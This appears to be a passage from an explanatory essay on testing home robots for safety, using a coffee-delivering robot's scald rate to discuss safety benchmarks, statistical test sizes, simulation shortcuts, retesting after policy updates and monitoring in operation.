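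Recordings are easier to judge. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) proposed that auditors mark each stretch of a robot's trajectory as acceptable or not, and that the buyer receive the results on a specification sheet. He concedes that the scheme is impractical as described, mainly because people would have to supervise training for hours or days. Judging a few dozen borderline deliveries is much less work. The user and a visitor could watch recordings of the robot passing at 1.2 m and at 0.8 m, with a full cup and a half-full one, and say which passes they would accept.

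Human reviewers should answer before they see the monitor's verdict. In the audit of SafeManip, a reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the monitors had found in the demonstrations, and agreed with the monitors that 19 other cases had none. But the viewer displayed the monitor's verdict and reasons, which may have influenced the reviewer, since participants in the capture-the-flag study readily agreed with what they were shown. Nineteen cases are also too few to estimate how often the monitors miss violations.

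### Succeeding at the task and breaking the rules

SafeVLA-Bench and SafeManip both add safety rules to simulated tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa's kitchens without changing the tasks. Fan and colleagues tested 24 robot models for eight kinds of violation, such as contact above 200 N, moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Huang and colleagues tested seven models, with rules that also cover hygiene and when to release an object.

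| Runs with at least one violation | SafeVLA-Bench | SafeManip |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks (LIBERO) | 18–28% | 3–27% |
| Kitchen tasks (RoboCasa) | 47–59% | 29–42% |

The ranges go from the best model to the worst. Many of the runs with violations count as successes on the original benchmarks. Fifteen models in SafeVLA-Bench completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke a rule in at least 18% of runs. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs contained a violation.

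More capable models weren't reliably safer. Fan and colleagues compared five models in the kitchens. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Huang and colleagues compared three released versions of one model that differed only in their training data. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the number of violations per opportunity (an event that makes a rule apply, such as the start of a grasp) hardly changed. They also suggest that the most capable models can be the least safe on complex tasks, but their evidence is a correlation across five models that isn't statistically significant. On the tabletop tasks, the more capable models were clearly safer.

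Counting violations per opportunity also has a drawback, because it can favour a clumsy robot. A robot that needs five attempts to grasp the cup creates five opportunities, so one drop gives it a violation rate of 20%. A robot that grasps the cup once and drops it has a rate of 100%, even though the result for the visitor is the same. For a specification, violations per delivery are the better measure, and violations per opportunity help to explain them.

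None of these figures is an injury rate. The scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people, and its 200 N limit on contact with furniture is based on a standard for contact with people. The simulator also calculates contact only once per step, so the peak forces are partly artefacts. When Fan and colleagues ignored any excess force that lasted less than a tenth of a second, 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs still broke a rule, so momentary spikes explain only part of the gap.

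The two benchmarks also disagree. Both tested the same five models on short kitchen tasks, but SafeManip reports violations in 12% of those runs on average, and the figures in SafeVLA-Bench average 52%. The tasks and starting positions may differ, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the rules on contact, which made far more difference here than the choice of model. SafeManip has no limit on force and ignores forbidden contact that lasts up to a second, while SafeVLA-Bench counts a single step above 200 N as a violation. A robot that slams a cup against a shelf can therefore pass SafeManip and fail SafeVLA-Bench, and one that leans gently on the shelf for two seconds can do the opposite.

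The gap does show that a success rate contains little information about how a robot completed a task. A company can also use the rules to improve the policy. Fan and colleagues trained one model to prefer its own safe successes to its unsafe ones, which raised the share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. However, they used the same rules to label the training runs and score the test, so the improvement doesn't measure harms that the rules leave out.

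### How many deliveries a test needs

If the visitor's true scald rate is p, the chance of n independent deliveries without a scald is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 4 in 10,000, this probability falls to 5% at n = 7,488. If a company requires about 7,500 deliveries without a scald, a policy at or above the limit will therefore pass at most one time in twenty. "95% confidence" refers to this bound on wrong approvals and doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot is safe.

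The test is hard on good policies too. The detour scalds the visitor exactly 4 times per 10,000, so it satisfies the specification and fails the test 19 times out of 20. To pass four times out of five, a policy needs a true rate of about 0.3, less than a tenth of the limit. Allowing some scalds makes the test fairer but longer:

| Scalds allowed in the test | Deliveries needed | True rate per 10,000 that passes four times in five |
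|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 11,900 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 26,300 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 48,600 | 2.0 |

At four cups a day, one robot would need about five years to complete the deliveries in the first row and 33 years for those in the last. A limit of 0.1 severe scalds per 10,000 would require about 300,000 deliveries without one, which would take two centuries. Testers can at least avoid scalding anyone by using lukewarm water and counting splashes. SafeVLA-Bench runs each policy 900 times in the kitchens. That is enough to estimate rates near 50%, but 900 runs without a violation would only show that the rate is below about 33 per 10,000.

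*CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same steep rise in the amount of testing needed as a policy's true rate approaches the limit, and recommends starting with a small test and continuing only while approval still looks possible. Stopping early because the results look good risks approving a policy that was only lucky, unless the company uses a test designed for repeated looks at the data. Giving up early doesn't carry that risk.

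The formula also assumes that deliveries are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. For claims about objects new to the robot, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. The same must hold for visitors. If 50 volunteers each receive 150 deliveries and nobody gets splashed, the test has 7,500 deliveries but only 50 people. At 95% confidence, the robot could still splash up to 5.8% of visitors at least once in 150 deliveries, perhaps because they step backwards without looking.

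### Shortcuts and their assumptions

A simulator can run a million deliveries overnight and measure the simulated scald rate very precisely. It measures the real rate only if the coffee sloshes and the visitors move as they do in reality. If the simulator reproduces the causes of only half the real scalds, the real rate is twice the measured one, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

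Accelerated testing concentrates on difficult situations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) looks for the conditions under which a policy fails about half the time and samples mostly around them. Suppose that visitors step back suddenly in one delivery in 1,000, and that the robot scalds them only then. To keep the overall rate at 4 per 10,000, it may scald at most 40% of the people who step back. Six staged trials of stepping back without a splash are enough to show that, instead of 7,500 trials. But if real visitors step back once in 100 deliveries, the same six trials show only that the rate is below about 39 per 10,000. The trials also don't test for any other cause of scalds.

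Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help, needs just as many trials for the same confidence, although its usual guarantee seems to require fewer. Suppose the testers measure how near the coffee came to the rim in each of 2,499 deliveries. If the next delivery comes from the same source, the chance that it is worse than all of them is at most 1 in 2,500, or 4 per 10,000. This figure is an average over all the sets of 2,499 deliveries the testers might have recorded. For the set they have, there is a 37% chance that the true rate of worse deliveries is above 4 per 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes the same 7,488 deliveries as before.

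*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to unseen tasks and makes no assumption about how the policy was trained. Like KnowNo's, though, this guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the sample tasks.

### After an update

A retrained policy is a new policy, and its scald rate may be different even if the engineers changed only how it folds towels. Huang and colleagues compared released versions of one model. Between the first version and the last, the rate at which the robot lost its steady grip on objects fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, but the rate at which things missed their intended container, which for coffee means a spill, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. This doubling was not visible in the total.

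Some evidence remains valid after the policy is updated. The specification, the judgments of the people affected and the recorded accidents still apply, though engineers should keep some test scenes out of the training data. Measurements of the brakes and the cup remain valid until someone changes the hardware. If a separate safety filter limits the robot's movements, its safety proof holds for any task policy under the same assumptions. Data on how visitors walk remain valid only if the new policy doesn't change how they walk.

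The 7,500 deliveries don't count towards testing an updated policy. A company that updates its robots every month would need 63 test robots carrying four cups a day to repeat even the shortest test. Giving the old deliveries partial weight would save time, but choosing the weight requires an assumption about how much the policy has changed. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. If the company tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so an assessor needs to know about the failed attempts.

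Some training methods try to keep every update safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if its algorithm starts with a safe policy, later policies stay close to the safe set with high probability. This guaranteed probability falls linearly with the number of updates. If each update adds a 0.1% chance of leaving the region near the safe set, the guarantee drops to 95% after 50 updates. How close the policies stay depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates its constraints.

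### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

A test before release can't establish that a home will stay within the operating conditions, so somebody has to keep checking.

| Assumption | What the robot or company can monitor | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s | The speed of everyone the robot detects | People it doesn't detect |
| The robot brakes at 2 m/s² | Its deceleration at every stop | A wet patch it hasn't reached yet |
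| Homes and visitors resemble those in the test | How often logs contain children, wheelchairs or sudden steps | Types of people or events that the software doesn't recognise |
| The visitor's scald rate is at most 4 per 10,000 | Reported scalds | Unreported ones |
| The right people count, against a fair baseline | Nothing on the robot | Everything, unless someone asks them |

When a measurement contradicts an assumption, the robot needs a planned response. It can slow down if the visitor starts to jog, but if its brakes have weakened, it should stop carrying hot drinks until someone repairs the brakes.

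Rules that work in a simulator may not work as monitors in a real kitchen. SafeManip uses the exact position of every object and a complete list of contacts, which no real robot has. Of the nine signals that the rules use, Fan and colleagues say that three come from a robot's ordinary sensors, five need calibration and new thresholds, and one, the movement of uninvolved objects, needs extra equipment such as external cameras. In a trial on a low-cost real arm, they could judge only two of their eight kinds of violation, and only by watching video. The arm completed 26 of 40 tasks, but in four of those 26 the object slipped or fell before the intended release.

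Large fleets produce evidence faster than any laboratory. With 10,000 robots each carrying four cups a day, the detour scalds about 16 visitors daily. If an update doubled that rate, the company could notice within a day or two, provided people report their burns. If only half of them do, a true rate of 8 burns per 10,000 deliveries would be recorded as 4. Releasing the update to 100 robots first limits the harm and still yields 7,500 deliveries in 19 days, but it makes the visitors in those homes test subjects without their consent.
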